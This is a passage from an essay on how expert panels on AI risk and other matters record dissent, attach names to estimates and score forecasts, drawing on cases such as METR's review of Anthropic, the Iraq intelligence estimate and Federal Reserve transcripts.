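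Panels settle many objections by changing the text instead of recording a dissent. Suppose four members of a panel want to call a catastrophe "unlikely" and the fifth threatens to dissent. They may compromise on "a catastrophe is possible", which could mean a probability of 0.1% or 60%. Readers then see no dissent and learn less than they would from "unlikely" with one recorded objection.

### The International AI Safety Report

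World leaders called for the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Subject specialists reviewed early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations.

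The writers and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, considered the reviewers' comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". Their account of the process does not mention a right to a printed dissent. A country's nominee on the advisory panel can object, but the writing team decides how to respond.

According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it, but the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. This resembles Cooke's rational consensus, in which members accept a procedure without having to believe the result, except that here readers know who is responsible for it. The arrangement is better for accountability than for transparency. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI may escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal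 technology whose effects will spread slowly. They may well have disagreed about parts of the draft, but the list of advisers doesn't show which parts, or whose view prevailed.

The earlier editions also described disagreements in general terms. In the interim edition of May 2024, the experts acknowledged that they still disagreed on several questions about AI's capabilities and risks. The January 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought its severity made it worth attention. It didn't give the number of experts who held each opinion or the probability they meant by "likely". For the 2026 edition, the writers used research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to present more specific forecasts, which should make the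 probabilities clearer.

Describing disagreement this way suits a literature review, where the whole field's opinions matter more than the writers' own. It works less well when one adviser thinks the writers have misread a study, because that objection concerns the report itself.

### Rules at the EU, the IPCC and the UN

A scientific panel supports enforcement of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts in June 2026. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the panel's secretariat to publish the members' names, CVs and declarations of interest. The secretariat must also publish the panel's opinions, except where that would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

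No article mentions dissents, minority opinions or the publication of vote counts. The closest is Article 8, which requires the panel to adopt "rules related to voting, including through silence procedure". In a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline, so the result doesn't show which members agreed and which never read the draft.

The regulation does give minorities some power. With 60 members, the thresholds are:

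| Members in favor | What they can do |
|---|---|
| 3 | Request a hearing with outside stakeholders, which the chair may then ask the secretariat to organize. The conclusions are public. |
| 20 | Authorize the member leading a task to request information about a general-purpose AI model from its developer, through the AI Office, which may refuse |
| 31 | Issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about such a model |

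If 30 members want to issue an alert and 30 don't, the panel issues none, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to tell the public that half the panel wanted one. The panel could add a right of dissent to its rules of procedure by simple majority, but only if its secretariat, which the AI Office and another Commission department provide, proposes it. Members who explain a disagreement on their own must leave out confidential information, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't.

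Under the *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) should try to reach consensus on a report. If they can't, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Differing views on science go into the document concerned, as appropriate, and those on policy or procedure go into the report of the session.

However, the IPCC's members are governments. The scientists who write the reports have to argue for their views within their chapter teams, where review editors are supposed to ensure the text reflects genuine controversies. Authors who still object can leave. The economist Richard Tol withdrew from the team drafting a 2014 summary because he considered the draft too alarmist.

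The IPCC partly makes up for this by publishing its review drafts, the formal comments on them and the authors' replies. Its 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change drew more than 78,000 comments. A patient reader can find an objection that the authors rejected and read their reasons. A promise to incorporate feedback "where appropriate" does not guarantee that readers will be able to see rejected objections or the reasons for rejecting them.

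The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and asked it for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report every year. That clause keeps the panel from telling governments what to do, but it doesn't cover how the 40 members should report a disagreement about the science. The IPCC's wording would be a good model, except that the experts should have the right to record a view, because they are the members of the UN panel.

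### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

Outsiders can also publish their disagreement alongside a report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this with the *Risk Report* that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026.

They disagreed about how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI plausibly accounts for the increase.

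*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public account with the private version that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

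METR seems right about the wording. An estimate of 1.97 is less than 2, but it is so uncertain that it is almost no evidence of which side of the threshold the company was on.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but consider it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Readers can therefore see that the two organizations reached the same conclusion about risk but disagreed about an important step in the reasoning.

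Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not know this, because METR published its review on its own website more than two months later. The report did include a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, of the company's misalignment assessment.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a longer study under the same terms that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers move faster.

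Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included an analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Most of the study's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Outsiders can debate those assumptions but can't check the evidence that made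 most of the team settle on 2, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check, but defended the redactions as protecting business secrets that competitors could use to speed up their own research. The concern is reasonable because publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk that METR was trying to assess. But a company would make the same argument if the evidence were merely embarrassing. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full study, which would let someone outside both organizations check it without giving it to competitors.

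Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. This is stronger than the statement in METR's review, though the review was about July and Cotra was writing in November. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, which doesn't settle who was right about July.

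Anthropic's control over reviews has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report under terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because the public never sees the reviews that a company blocks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results.

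A review can also lead a company to change its report, and readers then need both versions to see what the review changed. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February report and published its original review, an updated one, and an account of the differences between them. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it had indicated.

### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

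It may take years to learn whether METR or Anthropic was closer to the truth, but the outcome of an older dispute, over Iraq's weapons, is well known.

In September 2002, members of the US Senate asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. These estimates are joint assessments by the American intelligence agencies, and an agency that disagrees can add its own view under its own name. The agencies finished the estimate in about three weeks, on 1 October. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

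Much of the case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program rested on high-strength aluminum tubes it had tried to buy. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought they probably weren't, but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

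The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research rejected both. It accepted the energy department's technical judgment and thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. The bureau believed that Iraq still wanted nuclear weapons, but that the activities it had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that the country was pursuing a comprehensive program to get them. It therefore declined to predict when Iraq might have a nuclear weapon. It also called claims that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

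The nuclear dissent was easy to find. It appeared under the bureau's name at the end of the estimate's summary, and the opening paragraph referred readers to it. The comment about African uranium was much harder to find because it was in a text box about 60 pages after the passage it contradicted.

But the estimate was secret. Three days later the CIA released a public paper stating that most intelligence specialists thought the tubes were for enriching uranium and that some thought they were for conventional weapons. The paper named no agencies and left out the bureau's rejection of the nuclear conclusion. A reader would have thought the experts disagreed only about the tubes, when one agency doubted that there was an active nuclear program.

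Congress voted to authorize the war the following week. Members could read the secret version, but *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. A White House official told reporters in July 2003 that neither President George W. Bush nor the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole document. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that experts disagreed about the tubes, but he did not mention that his own department's intelligence bureau disagreed with him.

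The decision might have been the same if more people had read the dissent. The bureau did not similarly object to the estimate's claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so someone could accept all of the bureau's argument about the nuclear program and still support the war. Many supporters also thought that a small chance of a nuclear-armed Iraq was reason enough to act.

The record became more useful after the invasion. The White House declassified the estimate's summary, including the dissent, in July 2003. American inspectors in Iraq concluded that the country had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. In July 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee reviewed the evidence the agencies had in 2002 and agreed with the bureau that it did not make a compelling case. In 2005 a presidential commission traced part of the error to the Army's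 National Ground Intelligence Center, which was supposed to understand conventional weapons but had wrongly advised that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets.

Investigators could do this because the estimate showed which agencies held each conclusion and on what premises. If the agencies had published only an average probability that Iraq was rebuilding its program, the Department of Energy's answer would have looked much like the CIA's, and the estimate would have left out the department's doubts about the tubes.

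The case is also famous because the dissenters were right. People tend to forget dissents that turn out to be wrong, so this case can't show how often dissenters should be believed.

### Masked disagreement and strategic dissent

Some panels prefer to settle their differences in private. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty describes a panel of geneticists that the US National Academy of Sciences convened in the 1950s to advise on radiation. They had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose for the public even though they disagreed about how much genetic damage a given dose would cause.

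Beatty argues that members of an expert panel worried about their credibility and authority, and that this influenced how they weighed reaching a consensus against reporting their disagreements accurately. Panel members can jointly accept a position, and treat it in public as the group's view, without each of them believing it. A reader who takes the joint statement as a dozen experts independently reaching the same answer will then be too confident in it.

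There is a practical case for what the geneticists did, because the government needed a limit and people who disagree about the damage from a dose can still agree on a sensible maximum. Similarly, AI panel members who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 30% could all honestly sign a recommendation that companies report serious incidents. This becomes a problem if readers take their signatures as agreement about the risk.

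Beatty and Alfred Moore proposed an alternative in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They think a group's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that a minority the others can't easily dismiss improves that discussion. Under what they call deliberative acceptance, members let a position stand as the group's even though some still disagree, and they report that disagreement accurately. If the minority confirms that it had a fair hearing, that may be better evidence of a careful discussion than a unanimous text.

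But panel members can abuse a right to dissent. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a small group of scientists, some with ties to industry, helped sustain public doubt about the dangers of tobacco smoke and about global warming, despite strong evidence. An AI company's ally on a panel could dissent to make the evidence for regulation look weaker than it is, and a campaigner could dissent to make the majority look complacent. Members may also stand out or stay quiet for personal reasons. Even a sincere dissent can mislead if a report gives one member as much space as the other 39, because readers may assume the panel was evenly split.

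Publishing the number of members on each side deals with the last problem. To discourage strategic dissents, a panel could require dissenters to disclose their interests, identify the sentence or premise they reject, and give their evidence. The majority could then reply. The State Department's bureau could easily have met these requirements. Someone who only wanted to create doubt would find it harder, though a clever lobbyist could still manage it.

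These requirements are safer than letting the chair leave out views that seem fringe, because the chair would have to know in advance which minority was wrong. In October 2002, only one agency rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

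## What attaching names does to judgments

The State Department's dissent on Iraq appeared under the name of a bureau, so no single analyst had to risk a career over it. An expert whose own name will appear beside an estimate has more to gain and lose, and may therefore give a different one.

Economists have studied how attaching names affects judgments mostly in central banks and among professional forecasters, and they describe two opposing effects. People whose work is visible to outsiders have a reason to prepare better, which economists call the discipline effect. They also have a reason to give answers that make them look good, which can mean agreeing with everyone else, disagreeing for show or siding with an employer.

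### Why a forecaster might shade a number

Suppose most analysts expect an AI company to earn $100 billion next year, but one analyst's own research points to $140 billion. The analyst trusts the research and the consensus equally, so an honest forecast would be $120 billion.

If the analyst forecasts $120 billion, clients who know how the analyst works will infer that the research pointed to $140 billion, and will later judge the research by how close that figure was to the actual result. But the analyst thinks $120 billion is the most likely result, and so would like clients to believe that the research pointed there. Forecasting $110 billion achieves this, so the analyst moves toward the consensus to look well informed.

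Clients who see through this will stop taking the exact figure at face value. The analyst can then convey only rough information, for example that revenue will be "above expectations". Something similar may explain why some prominent people call AI risk "meaningful" or "high" without giving a percentage, though they may not have a number in mind.

A prize for the single most accurate forecast pushes forecasters the other way, away from the consensus. An analyst who forecasts $100 billion has to beat many others with nearly the same answer, while one who forecasts $140 billion has almost no competition if revenue turns out high. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines both motives and plain bias in one model. A prize can have this effect even if the panel publishes no names. If LEAP's accuracy prizes go only to the top few, its anonymous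 members have a reason to exaggerate.

How experts respond to being named also depends on whether they know their own ability. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) summarizes the theory that people who don't know how good they are tend to conform, while people who do know may exaggerate to appear more confident. Newcomers have the most to prove, and the paper cites a study of stock analysts in which those with less than three years' experience of forecasting earnings strayed less from the consensus than their seniors did.

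Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested some of this in a laboratory. Subjects earned a reputation for being well informed by making reports, which evaluators compared with what happened. Subjects were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. That makes sense, because when everyone expects one answer, a report that contradicts it looks like a mistake.

Nobody can compare a forecast of extinction by 2100 with the outcome during the forecaster's career, so reputations will depend on what colleagues think of the number. This could make the pull toward colleagues' opinions stronger than it was in the experiment, even though the great uncertainty about AI's future might seem to favor honest reports. This is an inference from the theory and would be worth testing on an AI panel.

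### Committees whose members want to look competent

Reputation can also distort a committee that keeps its votes secret. Suppose a reform needs every member's vote. If it passes and goes badly, the public knows that every member supported it, but if the committee wrongly rejects it, nobody outside knows who blocked it. An unsure member is therefore safer voting no. Levy's *Decision Making in Committees* (2007) finds that members of secret committees comply with existing biases in this way, and that committees with public votes accept reforms more often. Secrecy can still produce better decisions when combined with the right voting rule.

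Members of Levy's committees don't talk before they vote. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, let members talk and reached the opposite conclusion about reform. They ran an experiment with 132 students in Zurich. In each round, two committee members had to decide whether a jar was red or blue. Each member had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant knowing the color for certain. Otherwise, the member saw one ball that matched the jar 55% of the time. The committee's answer was "red" only if both voted red. An observer then estimated how likely it was that the members were well informed, and members earned more when the estimate was higher.

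Suppose there are two members, Ana and Ben, and the jar is red. Ana knows this, but Ben has seen a blue ball. In private, Ben has no reason to hide that he doesn't know the color, so he admits it. Ana explains that she is certain, and both vote red.

If the observer can see everything, poorly informed members won't admit to being poorly informed, so Ben can't tell whether Ana knows the color or is bluffing. Her announcement of "red" still outweighs his one ball, and he should now think there is a 62% chance that the jar is red. But someone who knew the color would never switch, so if Ben votes red after announcing blue, the observer will conclude that he was poorly informed, and Ben will earn nothing. If he sticks with blue, he has a 38% chance of being right and looking clever. Ben therefore votes for the answer he thinks is wrong, and the committee gets the color wrong.

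The model predicts errors in 25% of secret decisions and 34% of fully public ones, and the students came close to both figures:

| What the observer saw | Errors with a blue jar | Errors with a red jar | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each member's vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, the votes and the discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

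Publicity made committees much worse at recognizing a red jar and better at recognizing a blue one. A "red" verdict requires unanimity, which members rarely reach when they stick to their first answers. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding a mistaken "red" might prefer the public committee. If an AI panel needs broad agreement to issue a warning, the same behavior would lead to fewer false alarms and more missed warnings.

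When only the votes were published (the middle row), the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with full publicity. This is surprising because, in theory, members who can talk in private should share everything they know and then vote together, so publishing only the votes should do no harm. When one member knew the jar was red and the other had seen a blue ball, secret committees never made a mistake, but committees were wrong 23% of the time when the observer saw the votes and 45% of the time when the observer saw everything. A panel that keeps its discussion confidential but prints names beside the final estimates may not be protecting the discussion as well as it hopes.

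However, the students couldn't learn more about the jar by working harder, so the experiment could measure the harm of publicity but not the benefit of better preparation.

### The transcripts of the Federal Reserve

Evidence on both effects comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States. Seven governors and the 12 presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks take part in its discussions, and 12 of the 19 vote at any one time. The committee published the votes, but members believed that staff erased the tapes of the discussions once the minutes were written. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the existing transcripts with a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for new ones. Greenspan had warned that publication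 would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) compared meetings from 1989 to 1997, before and after the change. Greenspan would propose an interest rate and then ask the others for their views. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with his proposal, even after allowing for the state of the economy. Their votes, which had been public all along, did not change, as Meade and Stasavage would expect if the transcripts were responsible.

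The size of the effect is less certain. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005), which covers the same years, reported that 28% of voting members and 34% of non-voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed rate. Meade later corrected an error and reduced these figures to 11.8% and 19.3%, compared with dissents in 7.5% of official votes. The correction doesn't mention the 2008 results. But *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), a larger study of 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, also found a decline in disagreement. Governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time before the change, and this fell by about 10 percentage points afterward. The rate among regional presidents fell by about 4 points.

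Hansen and colleagues looked at what members talked about as well as whether they disagreed. Among the 19 people on the committee at the time of the change, the average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions in the policy discussion, but used 30% more words and 45% more numbers. Members seem to have begun reading from scripts.

Other things changed in the 1990s, so the researchers also compared newcomers with veterans, on the theory that newcomers worry more about their reputations. In the first part of a meeting, where members describe the economy and can prepare in advance, newcomers' use of numbers rose by about 48% relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics, and both changes seem to reflect better preparation. In the policy discussion, where they had to respond to Greenspan, their statements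 fell by about a third and their questions by about half relative to those of the veterans. They also became slightly more likely to go along with the chairman, but that result is fragile. It lost statistical significance in one of the researchers' checks and did not appear when they used Meade and Stasavage's own record of who disagreed.

To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the topics one member raised predicted what others later discussed. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. But well-prepared people can be influential and still be wrong, and the researchers accept that this finding alone doesn't show that monetary policy improved.

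Iaryczower and colleagues tried to answer that harder question with a model of how members balance their information, their policy preferences and their reputations. They estimate that members were more likely to recommend the right policy with publication than without it, although publication made things worse in economic booms. The improvement came mainly from members hiding their usual leanings toward high or low rates to seem competent and unbiased, rather than from extra research. The estimate depends on strong simplifications, such as assuming that the economy is always in either a boom or a recession and that some members know for certain which it is.

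The same study points to a risk of divided loyalties. After 1993, regional presidents' recommendations became more sensitive to unemployment in their own districts. Publication let the public, including people in those districts, see what the presidents had argued for. In a simulated district whose unemployment rose from 3 percentage points below the national rate to 3.35 above it, the median president's preferred interest rate fell from 0.14 points above the one the committee adopted to 0.14 points below it.

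Publicity can also keep disagreement out of the meeting. According to Calomiris (2020), governors cast more than half of the dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but only 4 of 76 between 1994 and 2013, with regional presidents casting the rest. Calomiris thinks that members now settle embarrassing disagreements beforehand. Greenspan visited governors individually in the week before a meeting. Since votes were public before and after 1993, the transcripts may not be the main reason that governors mostly stopped dissenting. Still, if an AI panel publishes who said what, some members will probably talk to each other before the meeting.

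### Between full names and none

Panels have several options between naming every expert and naming none. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and the European Central Bank survey professional forecasters every quarter and publish the individual answers under identification codes. The codes stay the same across surveys, so outsiders can follow a forecaster's record for years, but they can't ask the forecaster to explain a bad year or find out whether the forecaster's bank stood to profit if people believed the forecast.

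Codes may remove less distortion than they seem to. A forecaster who has already published a figure for clients has little reason to give a different one in an anonymous survey, so any distortion in the public figure will carry over. Survey organizers also have to decide whether a code stays with the person or the employer when a forecaster changes jobs. AI researchers often move between companies, so an AI panel would do best to keep the code with the person and record each change in the type of employer.

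A panel can also show the names only to a few reviewers. Cooke's studies print experts' names separately from their coded answers and already keep a record that would make this possible. Reviewers could check whether employees of AI companies gave lower estimates than other members, or whether someone's private estimate contradicted their public statements. The public would have to trust the reviewers, much as it has to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Members would know that someone competent would look at their work, which might preserve part of the discipline effect, though nobody outside the review could hold them to account.

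Central banks have tried delaying the publication of transcripts more than any other approach. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay did not stop members from changing their behavior. After a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, the Bank of England chose an eight-year delay and agreed to publish transcripts of only the second day of its rate-setting committee's meetings. The committee had been debating freely on the first day and reading out prepared statements on the second. Schonhardt-Bailey (2014), in *Why Too Much Transparency is a Bad Thing*, describes Warsh's recommendations as an attempt to balance transparency with genuine deliberation.

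Hansen and colleagues favor this arrangement because they expect publicity to improve prepared statements and mostly harm open debate. An AI panel could copy it by discussing its premises without attribution and then asking each member for a signed written estimate. In the Zurich experiment, publishing only the final votes did nearly as much damage as publishing everything, which is a reason for caution. But those students had nothing to prepare, so they had little to gain from a second day.

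For AI, it makes sense for a panel to publish each estimate immediately under a code and add the forecaster's name once the outcome is known. The name on a forecast about 2028 would appear in 2029, when readers can score the forecast and the forecaster may have changed jobs. For estimates of catastrophe by 2100, the panel would have to pick an arbitrary date to release the names. A five-year delay would let most employees speak fairly freely about their current employer, but if a conflict of interest affected their estimates, the public would learn of it five years too late.

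### Experts with a stake in AI companies

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it and often own shares in them, so anonymity protects those who think the risk is high. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies not to punish or silence employees who raise concerns about risk. Six of them withheld their names, including all the signatories still at OpenAI. If a panel had required names, these people would probably have declined to take part or given milder judgments.

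But anonymity also hides the interests of experts who say the risk is low. Suppose that on the earlier panel of five, whose members answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the expert at 0.1% has most of their savings in an AI company's shares. Only a reader who knows about the shares can consider whether they are a reason to leave out that answer, which would raise the median from 5% to 12.5% and the geometric mean of odds from 4.4% to 10.6%. The reader shouldn't necessarily prefer the higher figures, because the shareholder may understand the company's safeguards better than anyone else on the panel.

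Experts can also have an interest in giving high estimates. An executive can gain from persuading investors that a technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, and a safety researcher's funding may depend on other people's concern about AI. Amodei and Hubinger both gave high estimates under their own names while working at Anthropic, so being named doesn't deter every employee from doing so.

It may be easier to voice concern at Anthropic than elsewhere, though, because the company itself talks a great deal about catastrophic risk. A high estimate might even be the conforming answer there, while an economist whose department considers the subject silly would feel pressure to give a low one. If so, publishing names would push the members of each group toward their own group's consensus. Readers would see less disagreement within groups and more between them, and might mistake this for a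 sign that the groups' evidence had improved. This is all inference from the research on central banks and analysts.

A large panel can reveal a good deal about its members' interests without identifying anyone. Roughly 27 of the respondents in LEAP's first surveys worked at leading AI labs. The institute could publish their median and spread beside everyone else's, and do the same for people who own shares in AI companies. A panel of ten with one lab employee can't do this without exposing that person's answer. It could still publish each member's declaration of interests by name, as the EU's rule for its scientific panel requires, and print the estimates under codes. Readers would then know how many members had a stake, but not which answers were theirs.

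LEAP could also test the effect of names. It could tell a random half of its new members that their names will appear beside their forecasts after a year, and the other half that they won't. If the named half spent longer on the questions and forecast next year's outcomes better, that would be evidence that names make people more careful. If their estimates of catastrophe clustered more closely around their colleagues' estimates, that would suggest that names make people conform. Some people would refuse to join the named half, which would also be informative, especially if most of them worked at AI companies.

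### Named estimates from November 2026

The public estimates that prominent people gave in November 2026 differ greatly in how much anyone can check later. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines this as an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can.

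This is a fairly good record because it has a number and a deadline, and readers can compare it with Legg's blog post from the end of 2011, which gave 2028 as the mean of a distribution for human-level AI. On the squared-error scale, where lower is better, 65% will score 0.12 if the event happens in time and 0.42 if it doesn't. An answer of 50% would score 0.25 either way. But somebody will have to decide whether a given system counts as Minimal AGI, and Legg's employer sells some of the likely candidates.

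In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Readers can check the two estimates against each other and against events, and can hear the other debaters' objections. Because the estimates have a name attached, readers can also find out that Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Its founders might be expected to predict quick success, so Erdil's relatively late date is hard to dismiss as salesmanship.

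Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *"Sock puppets"* (2026). The statement is attributed to a named person and includes a deadline, but it doesn't include a probability. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in the post *My views on "doom"*. That estimate wasn't limited to three years, so readers can't tell how much more worried Christiano has become.

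## Tracing errors to forecasters and premises

Readers can't score Christiano's "high risk" because scoring a forecast requires a probability, a deadline and an agreed way to judge the outcome. One of LEAP's forecasts had all three, and the event it described has since happened.

In 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the problem about the equations of fluid motion in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, Levent Alpöge released a formal proof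 of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, developed with Anthropic's model Claude, and the Lean community verified it the next day.

The standard measure of accuracy for forecasts like this is the Brier score, which averages the squared error over N questions:

B = [(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p_N − y_N)²] / N

As before, p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

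Forecasters do best under this score by being honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q.

The median forecast of 60% scores 0.16. An expert who gave 10% scores 0.81, and one who gave 95% scores 0.0025. What readers can learn about those experts depends on what the panel published:

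| Form | What a reader can learn after the event |
|---|---|
| Group figure | The median scored 0.16. |
| Spread | A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and scored below 0.04. Another quarter gave less than 30% and scored above 0.49. |
| Joint text with recorded dissent | Whether the majority or the dissenters were right, but no scores unless they gave numbers |
| Coded estimates | Each expert's score on this question and on every other question answered under the same code |
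| Named estimates | The same scores, plus each expert's employer, earlier statements and reply to criticism |

Murphy and colleagues published the median and quartiles, so outsiders know that some experts did very badly on this question but not which ones.

Even when forecasts are published with names, a single outcome is weak evidence about how good a forecaster is. A well-calibrated forecaster who answers 10% should expect the event to happen one time in ten, which gives a poor Brier score of 0.81. Suppose someone trusts two experts equally, and one gives an event a 60% chance while the other gives it 95%. If the event happens, that person should put only 61% on the second expert being the better guide, because 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 0.61.

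### The fine print of the Millennium question

The answer to LEAP's question is "yes" if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people who testify to substantial AI assistance have found one. Assistance counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably could not have been made without AI. Otherwise, the answer is "no".

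The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), which came three days after OpenAI's, described the problem as "apparently" settled. MathWorld notes that the institute still listed both that problem and the Riemann hypothesis as "active" in late November. The institute won't consider a solution for the prize until at least two years after its publication in a qualifying outlet, and mathematicians must also generally accept it.

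This hardly matters for the 2040 forecast, since the institute has 14 years to finish. But LEAP also asked about 2027 and 2030. If the Forecasting Research Institute treats "apparently settled" as a credible report, the answer for 2027 is "yes". If it waits for the prize process, the answer is "no", because a solution published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028.

Two LEAP members have published their forecasts for 2027. Dan Mayland gave 2% in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and Todd gave 7%. Their respective scores will be 0.0004 and 0.0049 if the answer is "no", which are both nearly perfect, or 0.96 and 0.86 if it is "yes", which are both very poor.

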